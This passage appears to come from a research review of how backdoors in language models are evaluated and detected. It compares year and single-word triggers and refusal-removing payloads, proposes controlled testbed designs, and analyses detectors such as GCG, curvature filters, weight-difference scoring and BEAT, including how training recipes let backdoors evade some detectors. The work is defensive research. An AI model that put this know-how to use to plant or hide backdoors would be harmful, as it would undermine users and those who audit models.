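Differences in payload and base model make most comparisons of trigger types unreliable. For example, Shen and colleagues' "SUDO" backdoor is stronger than their year backdoor, but it removes refusals in a general chat model, while the year backdoor affects the code a coding model writes.

In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues directly compared a single-word trigger with one modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, planting both in the same four chat models with consistent training settings. Their discussion gives "2024" as an example of the second trigger, although a summary table classes it only as a rare word. The table below shows compliance rates for the payload that removes refusals, with the rate without the trigger first in each cell.

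| Base model | Single word (%) | Year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 35 / 88 | 32 / 83 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 9 / 91 | 10 / 93 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 37 / 87 | 38 / 79 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58 / 90 | 56 / 88 |

The two triggers worked about equally well. The largest gap, 8 points for LLaMA-3, could be due to chance if the test had about 100 requests, as the rates suggest.

The year trigger did much worse with other payloads. When the payload was to change the sentiment of the answer, the single-word trigger succeeded on 65 to 92 percent of prompts and the year trigger on only 5 to 13 percent. When the payload was to refuse harmless requests, the single-word trigger succeeded on more than 90 percent in every model. The year trigger passed 90 percent only in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and reached 45 to 58 percent in the other three models.

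Li and colleagues suggest that a number such as "2024" is not distinctive enough for a model to associate with a new behaviour. That could explain the failures on sentiment, but not why the same kind of trigger removed refusals so effectively. Perhaps removing refusals requires less precise learning, because the model can already give helpful answers. Or the poisoned models may have become more likely to comply when a harmful request contained any added text, so that even a poorly learned trigger appeared to work. Replacing "2024" with other years and with unrelated tokens would test this, but the comparison includes only prompts with and without the trigger.

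A year can remove refusals about as often as a single word does in the same model, but it does not follow that the two triggers are equally specific or equally easy for a detector to recover. Hughes and colleagues planted both kinds of trigger in ToxScreen but report no separate compliance rate for the year phrase. They attribute the strongest refusal-removing backdoors in the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models to single-token triggers and to the phrases about Joe Biden.

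### The case for year triggers

Despite these problems, a year resembles a condition that a real attacker might choose. Price and colleagues point out that an attacker wants a backdoor to stay inactive during training and evaluation, and that the data used at those stages mostly describe past events. A trigger that depends on a later date can therefore stay inactive even if the attacker knows nothing else about the tests.

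The attacker also needs no access to the victim's prompts, because the system will eventually supply the date itself. A filter can't simply delete dates as it could a nonsense word, because they are normal and often necessary. Pallakonda and colleagues note that cleaning the input does not help unless the defender already knows the trigger. A testbed that uses only odd tokens as triggers would leave out this kind of attack.

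A year stated in the prompt is a crude version of the situational triggers that worry Hughes and colleagues most, because the model doesn't have to infer the date and an auditor can change it at will. A backdoor that depends on the model inferring the date from the news is more realistic and harder to test for, because no single phrase activates it.

However, more realistic backdoors are not always harder to remove. Price and colleagues found that ordinary safety fine-tuning was effective against their headline-triggered backdoors but worked poorly on simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. They present this as initial evidence from models of modest size.

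Li and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B show a similar pattern with the payload that makes the model refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the single-word backdoor from 95 to 70 percent, that of the year backdoor from 55 to 9 percent, and that of a backdoor triggered by a topic from 99 to 11 percent. Initial weakness can't fully explain the larger drops, because the topic backdoor started out strongest. Triggers with a meaning may be easier to train away because ordinary fine-tuning data are more likely to involve the same concepts, but this is speculative, and the results come from one base model.

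### A fair year-based test

A fair test should keep the realistic trigger but use a payload with a clear baseline. The builder should therefore start from a chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests, and make compliance with those requests the payload.

The next step is to decide whether the backdoor should trigger only in 2027 or from 2027 onwards. For a single year, the training data need refusals of harmful requests dated both before and after it. For a threshold, they need compliant answers to harmful requests dated in several later years. In both cases, the data should also include refusals of harmful requests with no date, and ordinary answers to harmless requests that mention the trigger year. The matched clean control will then also be trained on harmless requests that mention the year.

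The builder can then test both models on the same new harmful requests under several conditions:

| Text added to the request | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Measures default behaviour |
| The trigger year | Measures whether the backdoor works |
| Other years, including some absent from training | Separates an exact year from a threshold or a broader rule |
| The same number with another meaning, such as "the room is 2027" | Shows whether the digits are enough |
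| The same date in other words, such as "it is the year after 2026" | Shows whether the model responds to the date without its digits |

A sweep over the years 2000 to 2050 with 100 requests for each would take 5,100 answers per model, a tiny fraction of the cost of a token sweep. Let C_p(y) be the poisoned model's compliance rate when the prompt gives the year y, and C_c(y) the clean control's rate. Writing C_p(0) and C_c(0) for the rates with no year, the earlier comparison of clean and poisoned models gives the effect that the poisoning added to each year:

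D(y) = [C_p(y) − C_p(0)] − [C_c(y) − C_c(0)]

If D is high only at 2027, the model has learned the exact year. If D is low up to 2026 and high afterwards, the model has learned a threshold. Peaks at 2007, 2017, 2027, 2037 and 2047 would mean the model responds to the last digit. If D is high for nearly every year, stating any date weakens refusal in the poisoned model, so 2027 is not a specific trigger.

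D alone cannot show that the model is safe by default, because it would also be close to zero everywhere if the model complied with every request, dated or not. The builder therefore also has to report C_p(0). Small bumps in the curve can arise by chance. If the true compliance rate were 5 percent for every year, the highest of 51 measured rates would still be about 10 percent.

The list of effective triggers that the builder publishes before running any detector should include the years that activate the backdoor. Single-token searches need their own category because they cannot return a year that spans several tokens.

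*SilentCall* already has much of this design, including several harmless years, paired conversations and a matched clean control. Its agents upload credentials on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests, compared with zero for the control, so a year can be a very reliable trigger for that payload. Adapting the design to refusal removal would require replacing the payload and adding harmful requests, some with no date and some with later dates.

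To learn how much the year itself affects detection, the builder would also need a second model with the same base model, requests, answers and number of poisoned examples, but with a rare single token in place of the trigger year. Other rare tokens would replace the harmless years, so that both models had near misses. If both models met the compliance thresholds and a detector still did worse on the year model, the trigger would be the most likely reason, although the builder would need to train several pairs with different random seeds to rule out variation between runs.

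## Comparisons with clean models and varied training recipes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and activations, and can weaken its refusals, even when the training data are clean. A detector that compares a suspect model with the original release may therefore be detecting fine-tuning rather than poisoning. If every poisoned model in a testbed is fine-tuned and every clean one is an untouched release, such a detector can score perfectly by detecting fine-tuning alone.

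A matched clean control removes this shortcut because it lets us separate the effects of fine-tuning and poison on a detector's score, as with untriggered compliance. Suppose a detector measures only how far the weights have moved, and gives the original model 0, the control 9 and the poisoned model 10. The poisoned model looks very suspicious compared with the original, but 9 of its 10 points come from fine-tuning that the harmless control also received.

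### How much fine-tuning alone explains

Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change from fine-tuning acts on it. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, so a high score mostly reflects the base model. In a test on three backdoors, ranking tokens by raw score never put a trigger token first, but ranking them by how unusual their scores were compared with clean fine-tunes put one first all three times.

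Controls are just as useful for measuring behaviour. One of BackdoorLLM's backdoors makes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model refuse harmless instructions that contain "BadMagic". A model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, documents a control for this backdoor. The card measures how much the trigger raises the log-probability of the planted refusal relative to that of the correct answer. The increase was 2.408 in the poisoned model and 0.227 in the control. The control, which never learned the backdoor, therefore shows about 9 percent of the apparent effect, and a method that removed the backdoor completely should leave an increase of about 0.227 rather than zero.

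Tests of removal methods need their own control, because any further training may weaken a backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trains some backdoored models to ignore a trigger, and others on the same kind of text without the trigger to measure how much the backdoor weakens anyway.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also included the trigger in their controls' training data. One of their methods looks for tokens to which fine-tuning has made the weights more responsive. It ranked "BadMagic" first in both the backdoored model and the control, which refuses harmful requests with or without that word. The ranking therefore showed that the model had learned to respond internally to the string, but only a test of the model's behaviour could show whether the string affected its output.

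### Training harder or more gently than usual

Controls show what one training recipe does to a clean model, but a detector may also depend on the recipe used for the poisoned models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (EMNLP 2025) tests this on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, fine-tuned either to classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) or to recognise hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an uncommon sentence structure, and the payload was a fixed label.

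Yan and colleagues varied training intensity, their term for how thoroughly the model learns from the poisoned data. It depends on the poisoning rate, the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). The last column of the table gives the range of average attack success rates over the six combinations of task and trigger.

| Recipe | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | Training stops | ASR (%) |
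|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reaches 70% | 74–91 |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reaches 70% | 75–98 |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | At epoch 200 | 75–100 |

For each combination, accuracy on clean inputs differed by at most 2 points between recipes, so an ordinary test of ability would not reveal which recipe an attacker had used.

The researchers tested three model-level detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger. They look for a string t that minimises

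L(t) = average of −log p(target label | x with t added)

over inputs x that belong to a different class. The search follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to the string's numerical representation would affect the loss. If the search finds a string with a low loss and a high ASR, the detector reports a backdoor. PICCOLO searches over whole words, while DBS adjusts the search as it goes so that the result corresponds to real tokens.

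The third detector, a meta classifier, examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It calculates the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) classifies the model from these figures. Yan and colleagues trained the detector on 80 models and validated it on another 20. Half of the 100 models were poisoned.

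All three did reasonably well on an existing benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a long-running backdoor detection competition:

| Detector | Clean models classified correctly (%) | Backdoored models detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96 | 81 |
| DBS | 83 | 69 |
| Meta classifier | 100 | 69 |

The researchers then compared the recipes in 18 settings (two tasks, three triggers and three detectors). In 12 of them, both conservative and aggressive training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. Aggressive training was more effective against DBS and the meta classifier, and conservative training was more effective against PICCOLO. In the most extreme case, changing the recipe cut the meta classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech task from 100 percent to zero. PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its detection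 rate there could hardly fall further, which may explain some of the six exceptions.

### Why the recipe matters to a detector

Yan and colleagues explain the failures by examining models with the sentence trigger. After conservative training, the gradient still led towards the trigger, but the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search could reach the right string and reject it because its loss was too high. After aggressive training, the model fitted the exact trigger so closely that similar strings had no effect. The loss was therefore flat across a wide region around the trigger, and a search had no gradient to follow.

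The loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the success rates. When a trigger makes a two-way classifier choose the target label, the loss on that input is at most 0.69. The conservatively trained models chose the target label on at least 74 percent of triggered inputs, so the remaining inputs would need an average loss above 17, meaning the models gave the target label a probability of about one in 30 million. The loss and the success rate probably come from different measurements. The explanation is still plausible because stopping early does leave a higher loss, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

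The meta classifier failed for another reason. Aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, so the resulting figures looked unlike anything in the classifier's training set. Yan and colleagues built that set with TrojAI's default settings, which use learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoning rates of 1 to 10 percent. The aggressive learning rate was just above the default range, while the conservative learning rate and poisoning rate were both below their ranges. The aggressive models also trained for 200 epochs, so the slightly higher learning rate was only part of the change that could make the detector useless.

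The comparison lacks clean models trained with the same three recipes. Yan and colleagues report only how many backdoored models each detector caught in the 18 settings, so the false-positive rate under aggressive training is unknown. A detector retrained to flag large weight changes would catch the aggressively trained backdoors, but it might also flag every clean model trained that aggressively. The experiments cover only one small classifier, and the researchers acknowledge they did not test larger models or backdoors that remove refusals.

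### The conflict with a reliable trigger

A testbed needs triggers that work, and training on more poisoned data or for longer can strengthen a weak one. These results suggest that it can also change how easy the model is to detect. The aggressive recipe reached 100 percent ASR in five of the six combinations of task and trigger, while the conservative recipe stayed below 80 percent in five of the six.

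A builder who requires a success rate of at least 80 percent therefore also favors some training recipes over others. Judging by the averages, the aggressive models would pass in five combinations, the moderate ones in four and the conservative ones in one. The resulting testbed would consist largely of the models that are hardest for DBS and the meta classifier, with few of the kind that is hardest for PICCOLO, so a filter meant to ensure quality could change which detector appears best.

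Dropping the filter would bring back the problem of weak backdoors. A better approach is to vary the recipe while holding the strength of the trigger constant, for instance by stopping every run when triggered compliance on a separate set of requests reaches 85 percent. Yan and colleagues' models mostly differ in both recipe and trigger strength. Only the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews has the same success rate, 75 percent, under all three recipes.

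The amount of poison can change the kind of trace a backdoor leaves as well as its strength. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a detector that puts various prefixes in front of prompts and records how often each one produces the payload. It used one model for each number of poisoned examples:

| Poisoned examples | Highest ASR of any prefix (%) | Average ASR over all prefixes (%) |
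|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 28 | 7 |
| 20 | 53 | 9 |
| 25 | 100 | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | 32 |

With 15 or 20 poisoned examples, one prefix stood out and the others did almost nothing. With 25 or more, several prefixes worked because the backdoor had spread to related tokens. A detector that relied on the average across prefixes would do well on the models trained with 25 or more examples but could easily miss those trained with 15 or 20, and a builder who used only heavily poisoned models would not discover this weakness.

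Builders should record both whether a model's training data contained poison and whether its trigger works. The model trained with five poisoned examples had no working backdoor, and the detector gave it the same score as the clean model. Labelling it "poisoned" would count that correct result as a miss. A detector that reads weights can also find a trigger that no longer works. In one of Khilar's models, the method still ranked the trigger first after later training had destroyed the backdoor.

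### False alarms from a lower learning rate

Khilar's work provides a direct example of a clean model that looks poisoned because of its recipe. The detector subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune, the reference, from those of the suspect. Let ΔW be the difference for one weight matrix, and let x(k) be the vector that represents token k when it reaches that layer. The token's raw score is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

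over the matrices that read the token at that point in the network. The score is large if the two models' weights differ in a way that strongly affects how they process token k.

The next step compares this score with what is normal for clean models. Khilar calculates σ(k) for every pair in a group of clean fine-tunes, which gives ten pairs if there are five models, and takes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). The standardised score is

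z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

A model's overall score is its highest z over all tokens and all scanned parts of the network. The detector flags the model if its score exceeds the highest score among a separate set of clean models, which Khilar excludes from both the reference and the calculation of μ and s.

At first the detector flagged every backdoored model and no clean one, but all the clean models had the same training recipe. Khilar then tested clean models with a different learning rate. The detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate. Their scores were 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

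A smaller change to the weights looks more suspicious, probably because ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's. When both models are trained with the same recipe, much of the effect of fine-tuning cancels out. A model trained at a quarter of the learning rate has changed less, so part of the reference's change remains in ΔW. The clean pairs used to define "normal" had no such remainder. Khilar gives similar reasoning for ignoring layers whose weights have not changed.

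The remedy is to rescale each model's weight change before the subtraction. If D is a model's total change from the base at one point in the network, and m is the median size of that change among clean models, the method replaces D with

D′ = D · m / ‖D‖

After rescaling, all models have changes of the same overall size that differ only in direction. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in the run of 50 suspects. The score of one model trained at twice the usual learning rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

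Both clean results come from the same six models, so differences between models cannot explain the improvement. But six models are too few to estimate precisely how often false alarms would occur elsewhere. Two false alarms out of six are compatible with a true rate of 4 to 78 percent, and none out of six with a rate of up to 39 percent. Khilar also gives one figure for all six models, not separate figures for each learning rate. If the two flagged models were the only ones trained with the lower learning rate, the detector failed on every clean model trained that way.

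The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the highest of a few scores. If it is based on m clean models, a new clean model from the same recipe will exceed it with probability 1/(m + 1). Khilar's threshold for one base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is based on a single clean model, so a new one would have a 50 percent chance of being falsely flagged. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 19 clean models. Clean models also vary more for some base models than for others. In one comparison, the size of their weight changes ranged from 96 to 105 percent of the median for SmolLM2-360M, but from 60 to 127 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

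Rescaling corrects for the size of a weight change but not its direction, so a clean model trained on different data or with a different method could still look unusual. Removing refusals from a large chat model may also change the weights differently than adding the harmless payload did in Khilar's small models.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix, while a low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original matrix alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the weight change ΔW is proportional to BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and it can change the matrix in at most eight independent directions.

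Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their refusal-removing backdoor both ways and gave each version its own control. Each of their detection methods produces a ranked list of 72,558 tokens that should reveal what fine-tuning changed. No single word describes the removal of refusals, so they looked for words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The table gives the rank of the highest refusal word, where 1 is the top.

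| What the method compares | Adapter, backdoored | Adapter, control | Full, backdoored | Full, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 14 | 82 | 11 | 63 |
| Weights, with an improved decoder | 1 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 6,568 | 1,416 | 1,540 | 674 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 16,100 | 714 | 895 | 5 |

In the second row, the control trained with an adapter has a refusal word in second place, so the method has detected only that fine-tuning affected refusal. Without the controls, this row would look like a success for both versions. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the adapter backdoor from its control. Full fine-tuning leaves a gap between 7 and 44, which they call small. Comparing output probabilities is misleading because refusal words rank much higher for the harmless control than for the backdoored model. This is probably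 because the control had extra training on refusals.

The recipe with the adapter also had a learning rate 20 times as high as the other recipe's, five epochs instead of three, and a weaker trigger. To measure the effect of adapters, a builder would first have to match the strength of the triggers.

A stronger reason to include both kinds of model is that some detectors cannot work on one of them. One method from the 2024 trigger-finding competition ranks tokens by how far fine-tuning moved their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Petrowitsch and colleagues' adapters leave the embeddings unchanged, so the method has nothing to measure. The backdoor's trace may also be in a different part of the network. Khilar cites measurements on adapters in which poisoned and clean models were easy to separate in late layers and hard to separate in early ones. In Khilar's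 own full fine-tunes, the early layers were enough to identify the trigger. Khilar attributes the difference to the training method, although the models and payloads also differed.

Other detectors seem to depend much less on how the model was trained. *SpecGuard* (2026) flags suspicious prompts while a model is in service. It uses a small clean model to draft the next few tokens, which the larger model accepts or rejects, a common way to speed up generation. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the larger model rejects more of the draft. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector scored about 0.93 to 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), whether the model was trained with adapters or full fine-tuning. This makes sense because the detector uses only the model's output, not its weights.

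A detector that starts from weights can also work on both. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags prompts that push the model's activations unusually far along them. It reports catching 93 to 100 percent of triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent, across adapters, full fine-tunes and models trained by reinforcement learning. Khilar cites 56 percent for the same method, well below that range.

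A testbed made from public models can easily cover only one training method. The released models that *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* set out to test were all adapters, although the paper assumes an attacker who may train in any way. The researchers therefore planted one of the backdoors again with full fine-tuning and tested their detector on that version too.

### A procedure for varying the recipe

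*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) has a model pool that comes close to what is needed, though its models locate objects in images. For each of four combinations of dataset and architecture, the pool has 18 clean models and 18 backdoored models for each of three attacks, for a total of 288. The researchers kept only backdoored models that worked well on clean images and failed on triggered ones. They gave the clean models random learning rates, batch sizes and seeds, but for the backdoored models they describe varying only the trigger and the poisoning rate. If the backdoored models shared one learning rate, a detector could learn to distinguish them from the clean models by their training recipe.

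For refusal-removing backdoors, a builder could proceed as follows:

1. Choose several recipes that differ in learning rate, number of epochs and amount of data. Include both adapters and full fine-tuning, and at least one recipe outside the usual range.
2. Pair every poisoned model with a control that has the same recipe and random seed. Leaving out the poison makes the training set smaller, so keep the number of weight updates equal.
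3. Measure compliance with and without the trigger, and compare recipes only between models with similar rates. Report weak or failed backdoors separately.
4. Set the detector's threshold on some recipes and test it on others.
5. Report the detection rate and the false-positive rate for each recipe.

The fourth step requires holding out whole recipes. If a builder splits the models at random, each recipe will appear in both halves, and a classifier trained on weights can learn to recognize each recipe. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models of different training intensities to such a classifier's training set. That would probably help, but the classifier's score on those intensities would not show how well it handles a new one.

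Pairing each poisoned model with a control makes a small experiment more informative. A detector that responds only to fine-tuning should score the poisoned model above its control about half the time. In an experiment with five pairs, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of scoring the poisoned model higher in all five. ToxScreen already includes the controls for this comparison.

A single false-positive rate for the whole testbed can hide a serious failure. If a detector flags none of 90 clean models trained with the usual recipe and five of ten trained with another, its overall rate is 5 percent, but its rate on the second recipe is 50 percent. Estimating the rate for each recipe precisely takes many models. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 5 percent requires 59 clean models without a false alarm, and 20 such models show only that it is below 14 percent. Training that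 many is feasible for models with a few hundred million parameters but hardly for one with 70 billion, where a builder may have to settle for a few pairs per recipe and report the counts.

The clean models should also include some whose refusals changed for legitimate reasons. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their controls do not include a harmless fine-tune that deliberately teaches the same content as the backdoor. For refusal removal, the equivalent might be a model that a hospital trained to answer questions about drug overdoses, or one that a security company trained to discuss malware. Both would answer some requests that the original model refuses, even without a trigger, and a detector that flagged them would be of little use to an auditor.

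## What detectors find when the baseline is checked

A model's untriggered behaviour affects some detectors' scores more than others, depending on what evidence they use. This may be the model's answers, its activations, its reaction to incoming prompts or the text it has memorised.

### Gradient-based search

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a search algorithm that researchers developed to find jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues ran it on ToxScreen's poisoned models to see whether it would find the planted triggers. It builds a suffix of five tokens that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". For a suffix s, it tries to minimise

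L(s) = −log p("Sure, here is" | request followed by s)

A token can only be swapped for another whole token, so the search cannot simply follow the gradient downhill. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Start with five arbitrary tokens and calculate the loss.
2. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most, and keep the best 256 for each position.
3. Make 256 new suffixes, each with one token replaced by a token from these lists.
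4. Run the model on all 256 and keep the suffix with the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat up to 300 times, stopping early after 40 rounds without improvement.

One search can therefore test up to 76,800 suffixes. Hughes and colleagues also tried a version that needs no target phrase and looks for suffixes that weaken the model's internal refusal signal. Both versions found jailbreaks but no planted triggers.

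The target phrase may partly explain the failure. ToxScreen's poisoned answers don't necessarily begin with "Sure, here is", so a jailbreak that produces this opening could have a lower loss than the planted trigger, even if the trigger removes refusals more reliably. But the version without the phrase failed too. More generally, nothing in either search favors the planted trigger over another string that works.

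GCG's gradient search failed to recover the trigger even in OLMo-3-7B, which refuses by default and complied with only 1 percent of untriggered requests. A simpler method, the token sweep, ranked that trigger first. This is good evidence against using GCG to recover triggers.

### Scoring by ASR or by trigger recovery

Hughes and colleagues give two criteria for a detector's success. In their metrics section, a detector succeeds if the string it finds produces a high ASR, well above a clean model's. Elsewhere, they require the string to match the planted trigger. Taken literally, the second criterion is too strict for GCG, because a five-token suffix can never match the single token "pls". A fair version would accept any suffix that contains the trigger.

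The choice of rule can change the result of a comparison between detectors. In their earlier post, Hughes and colleagues report that the version of GCG guided by the refusal signal found suffixes with higher ASRs than the ordinary version. It is therefore the better detector by ASR, but the two tie on trigger recovery because both recovered 0 percent of the triggers.

The invented results below show which strings a rule based only on ASR would accept. The rule counts any string with at least 50 percent compliance as a success.

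| String | Poisoned model (%) | Clean control (%) | Success by ASR | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 85 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Phrase related to the trigger | 80 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Jailbreak | 90 | 88 | Yes | No |
| Useless token on a model that is unsafe by default | 55 | 55 | Yes | No |

The rule is also stricter for some models than for others. A suffix would have to add 49 points to OLMo-3-7B's untriggered rate to pass, but only 5 points to Gemma-3-12B's, because Gemma-3-12B already answers 45 percent of harmful requests.

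Trying the string on the matched clean control reveals the cases in the last two rows. This check is less reliable for strings found by gradient search, because the search fits each suffix to one model's weights. A jailbreak might score 90 percent on the poisoned model and 40 percent on the control, and look like a backdoor. It would be fairer to run the whole search separately on each model and compare the best ASRs. If the search does equally well on the control, its success on the poisoned model is not evidence of poisoning.

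### The refusal direction

A chat model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests even before it starts to answer. Subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones gives a vector called the refusal direction:

d = average of h(harmful requests) − average of h(harmless requests)

Here h is the activation at a given layer. The further a new request's activation lies along d, the more likely the model is to refuse. The length of d measures how far apart the two kinds of request are in the model's activations.

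In their post, Hughes and colleagues compared the length of this vector, layer by layer, in clean fine-tunes and in models with refusal-removing or negative-tone backdoors. They write that the poisoned models follow the clean one almost exactly for four of the six base models, but they then name three exceptions, not two. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, poisoning made the vector slightly shorter in the middle layers, as a defender might expect from a refusal-removing backdoor, but they consider the gap too small to use for detection.

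A backdoor that works as intended should produce this result. If the model still refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, it still has to tell them apart from harmless ones, so the vector measured on those requests should not shrink much.

The three exceptions are the base models with the highest untriggered compliance in ToxScreen's main table, at 13, 23 and 45 percent, against 11, 1 and 0 percent for the others. If the two facts were unrelated, this match would occur one time in 20. The length of the vector may therefore reflect how often a model refuses by default. The evidence is weak, since 13 and 11 percent are nearly equal and the comparison includes negative-tone backdoors, which should not affect refusal. But if this explanation is right, a detector based on this length would score best on models that are unsafe by default and miss the well-made backdoors.

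### Curvature as a filter for jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues had more success with a measure of how the model's weights and its input jointly determine refusal. They start with a refusal score B, which is the activation's component along the refusal direction:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d̂

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers, x is the input, and d̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The derivative of B with respect to θ shows how strongly refusal depends on each weight. Differentiating again, this time with respect to x, shows how that dependence changes with the input:

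M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M is a very large matrix. The curvature statistic σ₁ is its largest singular value, meaning the most that M can stretch any input change of length 1. The researchers estimate it without ever writing out the matrix. The suppression ratio then compares σ₁ with and without a candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(request with c) / σ₁(request alone)

A toy model with one weight shows why this might separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let B = θx − j, where j is anything else that pushes the model towards answering. The second derivative is 1. A jailbreak that increases j lowers the refusal score but leaves the derivative at 1, so ρ = 1. A trigger that bypasses most of the refusal mechanism might instead change the score to B = 0.2θx − j, which gives ρ = 0.2. Hughes and colleagues hypothesize that planted triggers behave like the second case.

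Their results fit this reasonably well. They shortlist strings with an ASR of at least 30 percent, then discard those with a ratio above 0.80. According to the paper, this removes most of the false candidates and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. Related phrases about Trump and Obama also activate the Biden backdoor, and the filter would correctly keep them because their ratios were 0.14 to 0.22.

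However, Hughes and colleagues do not give figures for "most" and "nearly all". Their chart also averages results for the planted triggers over payloads, with one point for each base model. This average could hide a trigger that failed the filter.

The models' default behaviour affects this result because it determines how many false candidates the filter must remove. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced 53 percent compliance, so at least half of the roughly 24,000 tokens in the sweep would pass the 30 percent mark. Even a filter that removed 99 percent of them would leave about 120. If random tokens produced only 5 percent compliance, practically none would reach 30 percent by chance, and the shortlist would contain little besides the trigger and strings that really weaken refusal. The filter therefore removes the most candidates on models that would make poor test cases anyway.

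Default compliance can also hide a real trigger. The ratio works because σ₁ is large on a request that the model refuses. If the model already answers a request, there is little left for the trigger to suppress. Suppose the ratio is 0.2 on requests that the model refuses by default and 1 on those it answers. With untriggered compliance U, the average ratio is

0.2 + 0.8U

At 45 percent untriggered compliance, the average is 0.56, and the trigger still passes. Above 75 percent, the average exceeds 0.80, and the filter discards the trigger. A researcher can avoid this by measuring the ratio only on requests that the model refuses.

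The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in its results, without explaining the change. In the example above, the filter would lose the trigger at about 63 percent untriggered compliance with a cut-off of 0.70, compared with 75 percent at 0.80. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing where the planted triggers fell, they partly fitted the filter to the triggers used to test it. Choosing the cut-off on some base models and testing it on the others would show whether it works on models that weren't used to choose it.

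In the earlier post, Hughes and colleagues present curvature as a detector in its own right. They combine it with the refusal score to scan the vocabulary, and report that this recovers the planted trigger 42 percent of the time. They do not say how many models this covers, but the accompanying chart plots six base models with two payloads each, and five out of 12 would be 42 percent. If the figure comes from those 12, its 95 percent interval runs from 15 to 72 percent.

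The later paper reports no recovery rate for curvature and uses it only to filter strings that already have a high ASR. Ranking by ASR alone put the trigger first in 14 of 28 configurations (50 percent), although the two percentages may come from different sets of models. Curvature now looks more useful for telling backdoors from jailbreaks than for finding triggers.

### Screening inputs with a harmful probe

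*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BEAT, an input-level detector designed for backdoors that remove refusal. BEAT attaches each user prompt to a probe, which is a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and checks whether the model still refuses. A prompt that contains the trigger should stop the model from refusing the probe, while an ordinary prompt should make little difference. The defender does not need to know the trigger or have access to the weights.

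BEAT samples ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the combined text, and keeps only the first ten tokens of each. A small language model turns these openings into vectors. BEAT calculates the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the least total change needed to turn one into the other, and flags the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a word, a phrase and a long quotation as triggers for each. They also tested the five poisoned models from the 2024 competition. BEAT's average AUROC was 99.6 percent, where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is chance. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it detected every triggered prompt across these tests. When the researchers set the threshold from harmless prompts, as an operator would have to, the false alarm rate on Mistral-7B rose slightly, to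 7 or 8 percent.

These are excellent scores, but they depend on the model refusing the probe. Suppose all refusals have the same vector, all compliant answers have another, and the distance between the two vectors is D. If the model answers the probe with probability u on its own and with probability t when a triggered prompt follows, the expected signal is approximately

D · (t − u)

Apart from the constant D, this is the trigger margin measured on the probe. As u rises, the signal shrinks and chance variation between two sets of ten answers usually grows. For t = 95 percent, the calculation gives these values.

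| Compliance with the probe alone (%) | Change caused by the trigger (points) | Standard deviation from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 |
| 45 | 50 | 22 |
| 84 | 11 | 16 |

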